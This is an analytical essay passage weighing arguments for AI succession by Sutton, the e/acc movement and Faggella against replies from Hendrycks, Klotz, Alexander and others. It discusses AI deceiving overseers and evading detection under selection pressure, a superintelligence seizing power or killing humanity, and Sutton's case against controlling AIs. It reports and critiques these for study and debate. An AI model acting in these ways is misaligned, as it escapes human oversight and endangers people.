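Williams argued that humans matter to themselves, but that the universe has no point of view from which they are either important or unimportant. People who care especially about humans are therefore not making a mistake about how much humans matter to the universe. He also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. A racist seldom gives someone's skin colour as a complete reason, and usually adds a false claim about intelligence or character. But people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason to help someone, without feeling the need to add anything.

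Williams imagined that wise and well-meaning aliens come to rule the Earth and conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human found their arguments convincing and sided with them, Williams thought the right response would be to ask that person which side he was on.

The question is effective because the aliens threaten living people. Those people could resist in self-defence, without any loyalty to their species, and a friendly visitor from another planet could reasonably take their side. The story is therefore a weaker argument against Shiller, because his proposal threatens nobody. If the last humans die peacefully of old age, surrounded by artificial children they chose to have, it is much less obvious that there are two sides.

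Sigal Samuel makes a related point in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Successionists tell people to step aside for a more valuable species, and she asks to whom it would be more valuable. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to de Garis, who treated the universe's indifference as evidence that humans don't matter. It is less effective against Shiller, because his artificial beings would be valuable to themselves, and he can say that their lives would matter to them at least as much as ours matter to us. Some humans would also be delighted to have such successors. Samuel's claim gives people who value humanity a reason to protect it, but it doesn't show that those who want something else are mistaken.

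Another defence of favouring humans rests on a comparison with family. A woman who could exchange her brother for a kinder, cleverer and happier stranger would refuse, even if nobody would suffer. She doesn't love him for being better than other people, so finding someone better gives her no reason to replace him. On this view, anyone who asks people to prefer better successors misunderstands what it is to care about someone.

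The comparison is persuasive about people who already exist. It is harder to apply to a species, because we have never met most of its members and cannot yet love people who will be born in 500 years. Instinct does not justify this preference either, because people also have instincts to hurt their rivals, which they try to control. The comparison does show that it matters how change happens. Parents usually accept that their distant descendants will be very different from them, if each generation chooses its own changes and values its children for their own sake. People could become posthuman in this way without anyone being replaced, and many who reject replacement would not object.

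### What has to continue

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, gives a reason to want humanity to continue that does not depend on kinship. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. He thinks most people would be deeply distressed in both cases and would find many of their activities pointless. A scientist might see little reason to start work on a cure for cancer that would take a century to find. Scheffler concludes that we depend more than we realise on other people living after us, even if they are strangers.

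Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Someone who loved an old language but saw no reason to keep it alive would be hard to understand. If Scheffler is right, people who value human friendships, songs and traditions have a reason to preserve these particular things, and the availability of better ones would not fully remove that reason. Replacing humanity would then be a greater loss than Shiller allows, because a world with more well-being might still have lost nearly everything people cared about.

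But the same ideas can support building successors. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial beings could provide what Scheffler calls a collective afterlife, which Danaher describes as "human-like lives that continue in this universe after we die". Such beings could finish our mathematics, perform our music and remember what we did. Scheffler's examples do not show that only biological humans could do these things.

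Some projects could continue without humans better than others. A mathematician would lose little if artificial colleagues finished proving a theorem, but a priest who hopes that people will still take communion in a thousand years, or a cook who is handing down family recipes, may lose their project entirely. A successor would also need to care about what it inherited, which an AI that stored every song ever recorded but never wanted to hear one would not. Scheffler's argument therefore favours human-like successors over alien ones, and gives people a reason to keep human communities going alongside them.

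### Whether AIs and their makers may be partial too

If humans may favour their own kind, it seems that others may do the same. A superintelligence could reason that it cares most about AIs, just as we care most about humans, and take our resources for AIs. A developer who loves the idea of greater minds more than he loves humanity could likewise say he is acting on his preference, as other people act on theirs.

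The limits on ordinary partiality answer most of this. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education instead of giving them to a needier child, but he may not steal another family's savings or kill their daughter to get his own into university. An AI that respected the same limits could prefer the company of other AIs, but it could not wipe out humanity. The developer could spend his own money and time on what he loves, but as de Garis's Terrans pointed out, his love does not entitle him to risk everyone else's lives.

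These limits apply to humans too. If people create conscious machines that want to live, they may not destroy them simply because they prefer humans. But nobody has to create such machines. A machine that does not exist has no life to lose and no claim to resources, so declining to build one is not equivalent to an AI killing us. Favouring humans is therefore easiest to defend before these machines exist.

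This defence works only among beings who accept moral limits, so nobody can rely on it to restrain a powerful AI that has never cared about them. If two groups could not both survive, partiality would give each a reason to save itself but would not determine which should survive. People who value humanity therefore have a good reason to avoid creating that conflict.

### Human dignity and enhancement

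Pope Leo XIV defended the special standing of humans in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching). In a passage that Vox quotes, he writes that AI brings new forms of dehumanisation and that we have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this as an example of a common position that technology should cure diseases and relieve suffering but not try to augment the species.

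She finds the position inadequate because the species has never stayed the same. For instance, the food people ate after they took up farming reshaped their jaws. She is right that there is no fixed human body to preserve, but the Pope could answer that remaining human has more to do with how we treat each other than with our anatomy. A harder problem is where to draw the line between a remedy and an enhancement. A drug that prevented dementia at 80 would plainly be medicine, but if the same drug kept people's minds sharp until they were 150, it would be the kind of enhancement transhumanists want.

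The philosopher Peter Singer has a more basic objection to doctrines that give humans a special dignity. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), which popularised the word "speciesism", he argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If dignity depends on reason, some humans, such as newborn babies, have less dignity than some animals. If it depends only on being human, we need a reason why being human matters. Catholics have one, since they believe that God made every human in his own image. People who do not share that belief need another, and the same question will arise about a conscious machine.

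Singer's principle weighs each being's interests by their strength, and humans have a very strong interest in not being killed, so the principle does not favour machines either. But Singer's wider moral theory is utilitarian, and a utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy beings has to take Shiller's argument seriously. Someone can accept equal consideration without accepting that it is good to create happy beings. On that view, people would owe good treatment to any machines they made, but would not owe it to machines to make them.

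### How people judge extinction

Philosophers often say that some verdict about extinction is obvious, and psychologists have tested whether other people agree. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber ran a series of studies for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a version of Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars. The 2,507 participants were British students and members of the American and British public.

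In their main experiment, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and extinction. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference, as Parfit did. Other groups judged altered versions of the story.

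| What the participants imagined | Share who found extinction uniquely bad (approximate) |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills humans | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% |
| The catastrophe leaves people alive but unable to have children | 47% |
| The catastrophe kills humans, and participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| The catastrophe kills humans, who would otherwise have had a very long and far better future | 77% |

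Participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction. But in the basic version, most of them seem to have focused on the deaths, which are already terrible when 80% of people die. More of them treated the end of humanity as a separate loss when nobody died, or when the researchers drew attention to the future. This suggests that the low figure in the first row reflects what participants were thinking about more than a settled belief that the future doesn't matter.

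Both Shiller and his opponents could draw support from the last row. It suggests that people care a great deal about how good the future will be, as he does. But the good future in the experiment was a human one, and no version of the story offered artificial successors in exchange. The infertility version is closest to his proposal because the species ends without killing, but the participants had not chosen it and nobody took humanity's place. Vox predicts that the average person would find replacement repugnant. That is very plausible, but to test it properly, researchers would have to tell people whether the successors were conscious, whether they killed anyone, and whether some humans could stay.

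## Sutton and effective accelerationism on evolution and physics

Shiller wants people to choose to be replaced by artificial beings, because those beings could live better than humans do. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, thinks that more intelligent beings will succeed present-day humans whatever people choose, and that people should be glad about it. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a mostly online movement, reach a similar conclusion from the physics of heat.

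### Sutton's four steps

Sutton made his case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He said that AI "could displace us from existence", which is Moravec's phrase, and that "we should not resist succession", according to Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the reasoning in four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
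2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. "Augmented humans" would include people who enhance their own minds. The argument doesn't imply that humans have to die, and a transhumanist could accept all four steps while still hoping that the successors will be people now alive who have become much more intelligent.

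"Inevitable" is also a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four predictions. If each had a 90% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%. Sutton used to be more cautious. In his mid-2010s slides *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the chance that people would ever create human-level AI at about 90%. He thought nobody could successfully forbid it because there was "too much value, too many independent actors".

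AI has improved so much since then that the second and third steps look more plausible than they did. The fourth is harder to accept. The most intelligent people do not rule human societies, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it. Sutton could answer that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and us would be larger than the gap between those physicists and the politicians. But a superintelligence able to take power might not want it for itself. An investment manager may control a billion pounds and understand finance far better than her clients, but she has to use the money for their benefit. If engineers could build a superintelligence that wanted to act for people, it might manage most of the world's resources without becoming humanity's successor. Sutton's fourth step therefore depends on the AIs having goals of their own.

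### The age of design

Sutton describes this succession as part of the history of the universe, in which dust collected into stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are *replicators*, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child, for example, without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks we are now entering an age of design, in which intelligent beings will build others that they understand and can therefore change quickly. He told Patel that we should be proud of bringing about this transition.

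The AI of 2026 does not fit the description well. Engineers grow it more than they design it, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, and the developer Connor Leahy told Lovely that the work is more like "poking something in a Petri dish" than writing code. Sutton's own slides recommend "meta-design", in which people design only general learning methods and let computation and data determine the rest. This has worked extremely well, but it means people make intelligent systems without understanding them, which is what he says replicators do.

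AIs will also be much easier to copy than animals. In the same interview, Sutton wonders whether an AI with spare computing power should send copies of itself to learn about distant places and absorb what they bring back. He warns that the new information might contain viruses or hidden goals and "could take over you". If an AI can sensibly refuse to let its own copies take over its mind, it seems that people can sensibly refuse to let AI take over their civilisation, though Sutton describes their reluctance as a feeling of entitlement.

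Sutton also said we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship would not be much reassurance, since the Nazis were human and we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little control over governments or atomic bombs anyway, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolutionary had in mind.

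### "Biological extinction, that's not the point"

Sutton was blunter with Lovely, saying "Biological extinction, that's not the point" and arguing that our understanding and consciousness can go on "without meat humans". In a 2015 talk, he had imagined that everything fails and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

Most transhumanists would agree that it isn't bad if humans are not the final form, since they hope for something better. The bad part of the story is that AI killed everyone. A man who murdered someone's grandmother could not defend himself by asking whether it was so terrible that she was not the last of her family. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on people. By that standard, an AI that killed people who wanted to live would have done something seriously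 wrong, even if it was conscious and wise.

Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the Turing Award, told Lovely that people like Sutton and Larry Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. He said he wanted to outlaw attempts to create AIs that could defeat humanity and would have "their own self-interest by design". Sutton could still give talks under such a law. The argument for it is the one de Garis gave his Terrans, that nobody may risk other people's lives without their agreement. But the words "by design" leave a large gap, because an AI could develop its own goals without anyone intending it to.

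Sutton thinks the greater danger comes from trying to control AIs. In his slides, he defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will, and predicts that super-intelligent slaves would become super-intelligent adversaries. He would prefer people to extend their empathy to AIs and set up laws and institutions for sharing power with them. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a 2023 discussion in Toronto, Sutton suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools.

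He is right that it would be foolish to build a powerful being with its own wishes and then force it to obey. But a machine that wanted to do its work would not be a slave by his definition. People could also avoid super-intelligent adversaries by not building them.

At the same discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Lovely notes that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident. Agüera y Arcas could say that accidents are not extermination, but a species can disappear without anyone hating it, as the dodo did.

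### From the second law to a movement

A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In July 2022, he and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022).

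The argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of atoms would look the same from the outside. Living things are highly ordered, but they obey the law because they create more entropy around them than they remove from themselves. A person, for example, eats food rich in *free energy* (energy that can do work) and gives off heat that can do hardly any work.

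The physicist Jeremy England has hypothesised that when an outside source keeps supplying energy to a collection of matter, the matter tends to organise itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of the energy. He calls this *dissipative adaptation* and suggests that it helps to explain how life began.

Verdon and his co-author argue that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case, since organisms that multiply use more free energy. In their view, intelligence helps organisms find resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because companies and states are larger "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources. Effective accelerationism aims to speed this process up and so follow the "will of the universe". For AI, this means letting the market find uses for it and working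 to move intelligence out of biological bodies.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that e/acc, "in contrast to transhumanism", has no particular allegiance to biology. The contrast is exaggerated, because the transhumanist Hans Moravec wanted to leave biology behind decades earlier. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* links the movement to the extropian mailing lists, where an earlier generation of transhumanists discussed mind uploading and settling space.

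The effective accelerationist argument begins with the claim that well-adapted matter turns free energy into entropy, but its stated aim is a civilisation that turns free energy into "utility". The physics is about entropy, while the appeal of a greater civilisation depends on utility, which is very different. Burning down the Amazon rainforest would turn a great deal of free energy into entropy in a few weeks, but it would be a disaster.

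### What England's work shows

England's derivation seems to be correct, according to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that works through it in detail, but e/acc asks far too much of it. The derivation builds on a 1999 result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−ΔS/k)

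Here ΔS is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, and *k* is a very small constant of nature. Suppose a 170-gram billiard ball rolls at two metres a second until friction stops it. The table gains about 0.48 joules of heat, including the energy from the ball's spin. The process would run backwards if the atoms in the cloth happened to push at once and set the ball rolling again. At room temperature, this is less likely than the forward process by a factor with about 50 billion billion digits.

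England extended this to compare two states, A and B, in which a system might end up. Four things determine which is more likely:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, in which the system has settled to the temperature of its surroundings;
- how easily the system could reach each state, and return from it, by chance;
- how much energy the system dissipates on average on the way there;
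- how consistent that dissipation is across the possible routes.

A state that involves more dissipation is therefore more likely if everything else is equal, but everything else rarely is. The four factors add up to the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If A gains 5 from its greater dissipation but loses 7 on the other three, the total is −2, and A is e⁻², or about one seventh, as likely as B.

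The essay's first example is a tree enclosed with its soil by an invisible barrier that only light and heat can cross. The sunlight that the tree catches eventually turns into heat, but so does sunlight that falls on bare soil. The tree therefore gains no real advantage from dissipation, and sooner or later it will die and rot.

The same is true of a planet. The Earth radiates away about as much energy as it receives from the Sun, and would do so without life. Mercury is smaller but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same total amount of sunlight, yet nothing lives there. To know whether life will appear on a planet, scientists have to study its chemistry, as they would without England's equation.

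England's result also applies only to systems that receive energy from outside, such as the Earth or a Petri dish that someone keeps shaking. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole is not such a system. His work may help explain how lifelike order starts in some places, but it gives no reason to think that the universe has a will, and he does not mention intelligence, markets or consciousness in it.

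### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if physics favoured larger and smarter civilisations, that would not mean people should help to create them. In about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life, but that gives us no reason to push the Earth closer to it. A commenter on the e/acc text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle the nitrogen in her body.

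In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton also calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and infers that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Accepting what we can't change can be wise, but that doesn't give us a reason to be proud of it or to hasten it. A dying man, for example, may be happier if he stops fighting his illness, but he has no reason to make it progress faster.

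According to a comment in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters of e/acc tend to answer this objection by saying that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. But if physics guaranteed the outcome, as gravity guarantees that someone who falls out of an aeroplane will drop, nobody would need a movement to promote it. A movement can make a difference only if the outcome depends partly on what people do, and then they need a reason to want it.

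Supporters can give a reason to build AGI by stating a value openly. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* argues that Verdon does not accept an AI that kills everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness is worse than one with more. On this reading, Verdon values consciousness and uses physics only to argue that competition will produce more of it. Sutton has separate reasons. He thinks it would be a great achievement for people to understand their own minds, which they have tried to do for thousands of years.

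Neither of these arguments derives an "ought" from an "is". But people can understand intelligence without handing power to a machine. Someone who values consciousness has to ask whether competition favours it, and whether more of it in the future would justify killing the people who have it now.

### Whether people could stop it

Sutton's first step is true, since there is no world government. But people can agree on one prohibition without agreeing about how to run the world. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed about very little, they signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. President Kennedy feared that year that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and no one is known to have cloned a person since.

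These examples support only a modest conclusion, because cloning people would make hardly anyone rich, whereas AGI might be enormously profitable, and nine countries still acquired nuclear weapons. Sutton is therefore right that AI's value and the number of independent actors developing it make it hard to stop, but both can change. AGI would be worth less to its builders if governments made them pay for the risks they impose. The number of actors is also small as long as only a few companies can afford the largest data centres.

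*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues more generally against control. The authors think society is too complex for officials to predict, so attempts to steer it from the top will fail. They also cite Fisher's theorem from genetics, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. They think regulation slows improvement by making everyone more alike.

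Although officials cannot plan a whole economy well, they can forbid one dangerous activity without predicting the whole economy. A council, for example, can stop people building houses on a flood plain without knowing what everyone will build elsewhere.

The argument from variety also assumes that failures stay local. If 100 towns try different bridge designs and three of the bridges collapse, the other 97 towns can learn from the failures. Nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone, and if 20 companies each run a 1% risk a year of building one, the risk to humanity is about 18% a year.

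Sutton's worry about central control is partly moral. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him warning that central authorities could abuse their power and become authoritarian. This is a serious risk, so any ban on AGI should grant only narrow powers, checked by courts. But people who fear tyranny also have reason to fear a superintelligence that nobody could overrule, because it would be a central authority with far more power than any government has had.

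A ban that only careful companies obeyed could make things worse, because they would lose the race to careless ones, as Shane Legg feared. This is a good reason to prefer a ban that governments can enforce over one that relies on good will, but it does not show that every ban would fail.

Trends can be a poor guide to dates, as an example from Sutton's slides shows. Sutton extends a graph of how well computers played the board game Go and concludes that a computer would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017. Progress was faster than the trend because a company decided to spend money on the problem and found better methods. Different decisions could have made it slower, so the early win doesn't clearly support Sutton's case.

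Even if succession is inevitable, it remains open who the successors will be and when they will arrive. A company's founder knows that somebody else will run it one day, but still cares whether it goes to a colleague they trained or to a thief, and whether this happens next week or in 40 years. If an AI that would kill everyone were certain to appear eventually, delaying it from 2035 to 2135 would let almost everyone now alive die of other causes first and allow several more generations to live.

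In his interview with Patel, Sutton accepted that succession could turn out well or badly, but he thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. Patel compared influencing the future to raising children. He said parents should not decide that their son will be president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values, Patel said he didn't think so, but that we can still give children a good education.

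Sutton's best reply is that the successors will make the final decisions whatever we teach them. He may be right about the very distant future, but the choice between uploaded people and machines that feel nothing would still be among the most important anyone has made, even if it didn't settle everything forever. Daniel Faggella, who coined the term "worthy successor", has suggested moral criteria for making that choice.

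### Whether the winners would be worth having

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Sutton and e/acc that evolution will shape AI, but concludes that this is a reason to resist. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, competes and passes on its traits, so it will apply to AIs if companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

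Selection would then favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread themselves with little regard for people. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so although it may seldom break the law, it will do better whenever doing so is profitable and nobody notices. Companies that lose business to it will copy it.

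Over many generations, even a small advantage in reproduction can let one type of AI outnumber another. Suppose the number of honest AIs multiplies by 1.10 each generation and the number of dishonest ones by 1.12, and the dishonest ones start as 1% of the total. They would make up about 6% after 100 generations and about 99% after 500. For humans, 500 generations would take more than 10,000 years. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. He also points out that one company building a kind AI would not be enough if others built less kind ones that outcompeted it.

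However, selection does not always produce selfishness. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals that were gentle with them. Customers, courts and governments can likewise decide which AIs spread. If inspectors usually caught dishonest AIs and shut them down, honesty would be the better strategy. Hendrycks accepts this, so he proposes careful work on AIs' goals, limits on what they may do, and institutions that reward cooperation. He sees the evolutionary trend as a danger that people can reduce, as doctors see the evolution of drug-resistant bacteria.

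His argument also wrongly assumes that the winners of a competition are the most valuable, as does Moravec's takeover argument. Verdon and his co-author say we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. They offer little reason to believe this. They also suppose that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence is complex enough. If so, competition might well fill the universe with conscious minds, but those minds might be miserable. Pain can help an organism avoid damage, and an anxious worker may do more than a contented one.

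In a 2024 essay in Noema, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objected to calling AI "superhuman" when it merely outperforms people at tasks. If we define intelligence as whatever produces valuable output, a machine can exceed us by producing more, and we forget everything else human minds do, such as caring for each other and reflecting on how to live. People who think of themselves as slow machines may also find it natural to give way to faster ones.

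Vallor's objection applies to Sutton, whose slides borrow the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". This definition is useful for an engineer, but the paperclip maker meets it easily, so intelligence alone cannot make an AI a good successor. Sutton could answer that future AIs might also care and reflect, and Vallor's argument does not rule this out. But he would then have to show that the AIs that gain power will care and reflect.

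### Whether intelligence helps a species to survive

Both Sutton and e/acc assume that evolution rewards intelligence in the long run. Klotz (2026) questions this in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have survived for some 450 million and single-celled cyanobacteria for billions. When an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, small animals with varied diets did best, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Bacteria also far outweigh humans in total mass. If survival or abundance measured value, there would be a stronger case that the universe favours bacteria than that it favours computers.

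Klotz goes further and suggests that intelligence may undermine itself. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons, and he thinks no other survival strategy creates such threats to the species that uses it. The threats arise because intelligence lets a species change the world faster than it can predict the results, so an AGI might have the same problem, even if it shared its makers' goals. He concludes that people who want to build AGI should have to show that they can manage the risks.

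The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because they are a whole lineage, and none of the species alive today is anything like 450 million years old. The equivalent for humans would be primates or mammals, which have also lasted tens of millions of years or more. Klotz himself notes that we see only the lineages that have survived so far, and countless unintelligent ones have died out. Unintelligent organisms may endanger themselves too. Some geologists think that when cyanobacteria first filled the air with oxygen, they helped cause an ice age that nearly froze the whole planet.

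Klotz thinks the best objection is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. In 2022, for example, a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which a less intelligent species such as the horseshoe crab could never do. He replies that people seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to manage them. That may be true of the last century, but one century of one species' history is far too little evidence for a law about intelligence.

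He also mentions that astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations, which might mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, or equally that life is very rare. Either way, this absence is some evidence against e/acc, because if the universe strongly favoured civilisations that capture ever more energy, we might expect to see some of them. It is much weaker evidence that AI usually kills its makers, since an AI that had done so could keep spreading through space and would be just as visible.

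Klotz accepts that survival is not the only thing of value, and few people would swap places with a horseshoe crab, however long its descendants might last. So his argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution guarantees a future for greater minds, but it doesn't show that greater minds would be bad. It also gives no special support to biological humans. People who made themselves ten times as intelligent without building AGI would be better at inventing weapons as well as medicines, so a transhumanist who finds Klotz convincing should worry about enhancing human intelligence too.

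## Faggella's conditions for a worthy successor

Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, but he says little about how to tell the difference. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, has tried to work out what a good outcome would require. He thinks the purpose of building AGI is to create what he calls a "worthy successor". In *Joscha Bach*, the notes to an interview with the cognitive scientist, Faggella says his series explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

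Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life, according to a 2025 Wired article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. People's preferences are a weak test of worthiness on their own, because a persuasive AI could win people over without deserving it. Faggella presumably means what people would prefer if they understood the AI well, so he has to say what they would need to know about it, and he names two traits.

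### Consciousness and growth

One trait is consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. In a speech that Vox reported, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. By this comparison, an AI that felt nothing could not carry the flame. He thinks that if an AI could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, we should consider letting it do so.

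Faggella calls the other trait *autopoiesis*. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word in the 1970s for the way a living thing keeps making itself, as when a bacterium builds and repairs its membrane. Faggella uses it more broadly, for the ability to keep gaining new powers and, with them, new forms of value. Life on Earth has done something like this. Early cells could do little more than feed and divide, but some of their descendants can see, make plans and write music. Faggella wants the process to continue beyond humans.

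Faggella has reason to ask for both consciousness and growth. A conscious machine that never grew might stay in one pleasant state forever, like the mind in Yudkowsky's example that replays its best experience. Growth alone isn't enough either, because a machine without consciousness could fill the galaxy with factories that benefit no one.

But a conscious, ever-growing AI might still torture everything it met, because a mind becomes more able to cause suffering as well as joy as it grows. Faggella's definition also includes wisdom, which might rule this out, but wisdom is a further condition and needs its own test. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes another of his descriptions, in which the successor has more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. Moral value doesn't follow from the other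 three traits, though "subsequently" suggests that it does. A company may be more capable than any of its employees and outlive them all, but nobody thinks it matters more than they do.

Autopoiesis also makes consciousness harder to guarantee. People would examine a successor before handing over control, but an autopoietic AI would keep changing afterwards and might stop being conscious. If the chance of this were 1% per century, the chance that it was still conscious after 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Faggella could answer that a wise AI would notice the danger and avoid it. That may be true, but people would then need to predict how the AI would develop as well as know what it was like at the start.

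### What he expects for people and asks of builders

Faggella told TechTarget podcast hosts Sutner and Ajao that humanity would most likely "fade out" fairly soon after AGI arrived. He doubts that people will have much control over this, but he hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among successionists who are open to replacing humans but explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying them.

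Humanity could fade out in very different ways. People might choose to have fewer children, as Shiller proposes. They might live comfortably forever but no longer run anything. Or machines might slowly buy up the land and energy that people need, until nobody could afford to eat. That last outcome would be bad even though nobody had attacked anyone. So Faggella needs a condition about how the successor treats people, as well as conditions about its mind.

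Setting conditions is worthwhile even if people will have little control, because a small influence over the rest of history would still be very valuable. People also have far more influence before AGI exists than they would afterwards.

Faggella asks AI companies to aim for something other than systems that serve people, which is what most of them say they want to build. He told Wired that his events were not about AGI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". He is less definite about the role of governments. He wants the right amount of regulation, according to TechTarget's summary, but almost everyone wants that. In *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, the announcement of his podcast, he says he will ask who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are. Those questions are a sensible place to start, because a company racing to sell AGI has little reason to find out whether that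 AGI would be a worthy successor to humanity.

Faggella's conditions imply that, before any handover, somebody would need a reliable test for consciousness, some way to predict how the AI would change, and the authority to refuse if the AI failed. A single company could not provide that authority, since a rival could go ahead anyway. A serious believer in worthy successors therefore needs international agreement, much as Yudkowsky does.

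### Other tests of a good successor

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives a longer list of conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts two stories. In the hopeful one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make strange art, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maker kills everyone and destroys all records of them to reuse the atoms. Alexander expects something between the two by default, and his conditions are meant to identify what makes the first story hopeful.

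Like Faggella, he wants a successor to be conscious. In the lucky case, he writes, consciousness comes with information processing in general, so any AI clever enough to beat us would be conscious. In the unlucky case, only a few useful kinds of processing produce it. He notes that human consciousness seems closely connected to brain waves, which existing AIs do not have.

Alexander would also be happier with successors who were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of an AI model can run at once, but he is not sure whether they would be many individuals or a single hive mind. This matters if friendship and disagreement are part of what makes the future good, since both need more than one person. It matters less on the total view, which would count the happiness of one enormous mind in full.

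His other condition is art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these are poor evidence of a mind we would welcome, because almost any goal requires them. Even an AI built only to make paperclips would study physics to make them more efficiently. Music is different, since it seems to be a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI optimised for only one task might lose any interest in it.

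Alexander thinks even all of this would not be enough. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He would want humans to defeat the aliens even though they are more advanced than we are and are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Bernard Williams told a similar story that relied on loyalty to one's own side, but Alexander relies on rights to life, liberty and property. He adds that aliens who would violate those rights are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept an AI that did not want to replace us by force, which is a condition on how a successor treats humans that Faggella's two traits leave out.

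Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asked in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* whether we should be pleased if an AI that did not share human goals flourished on its own terms. He was thinking more about what it would do with the rest of the universe than about what would happen to people on Earth. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. An AI worth 60 would not qualify, even though it might build a civilisation that most of us would admire.

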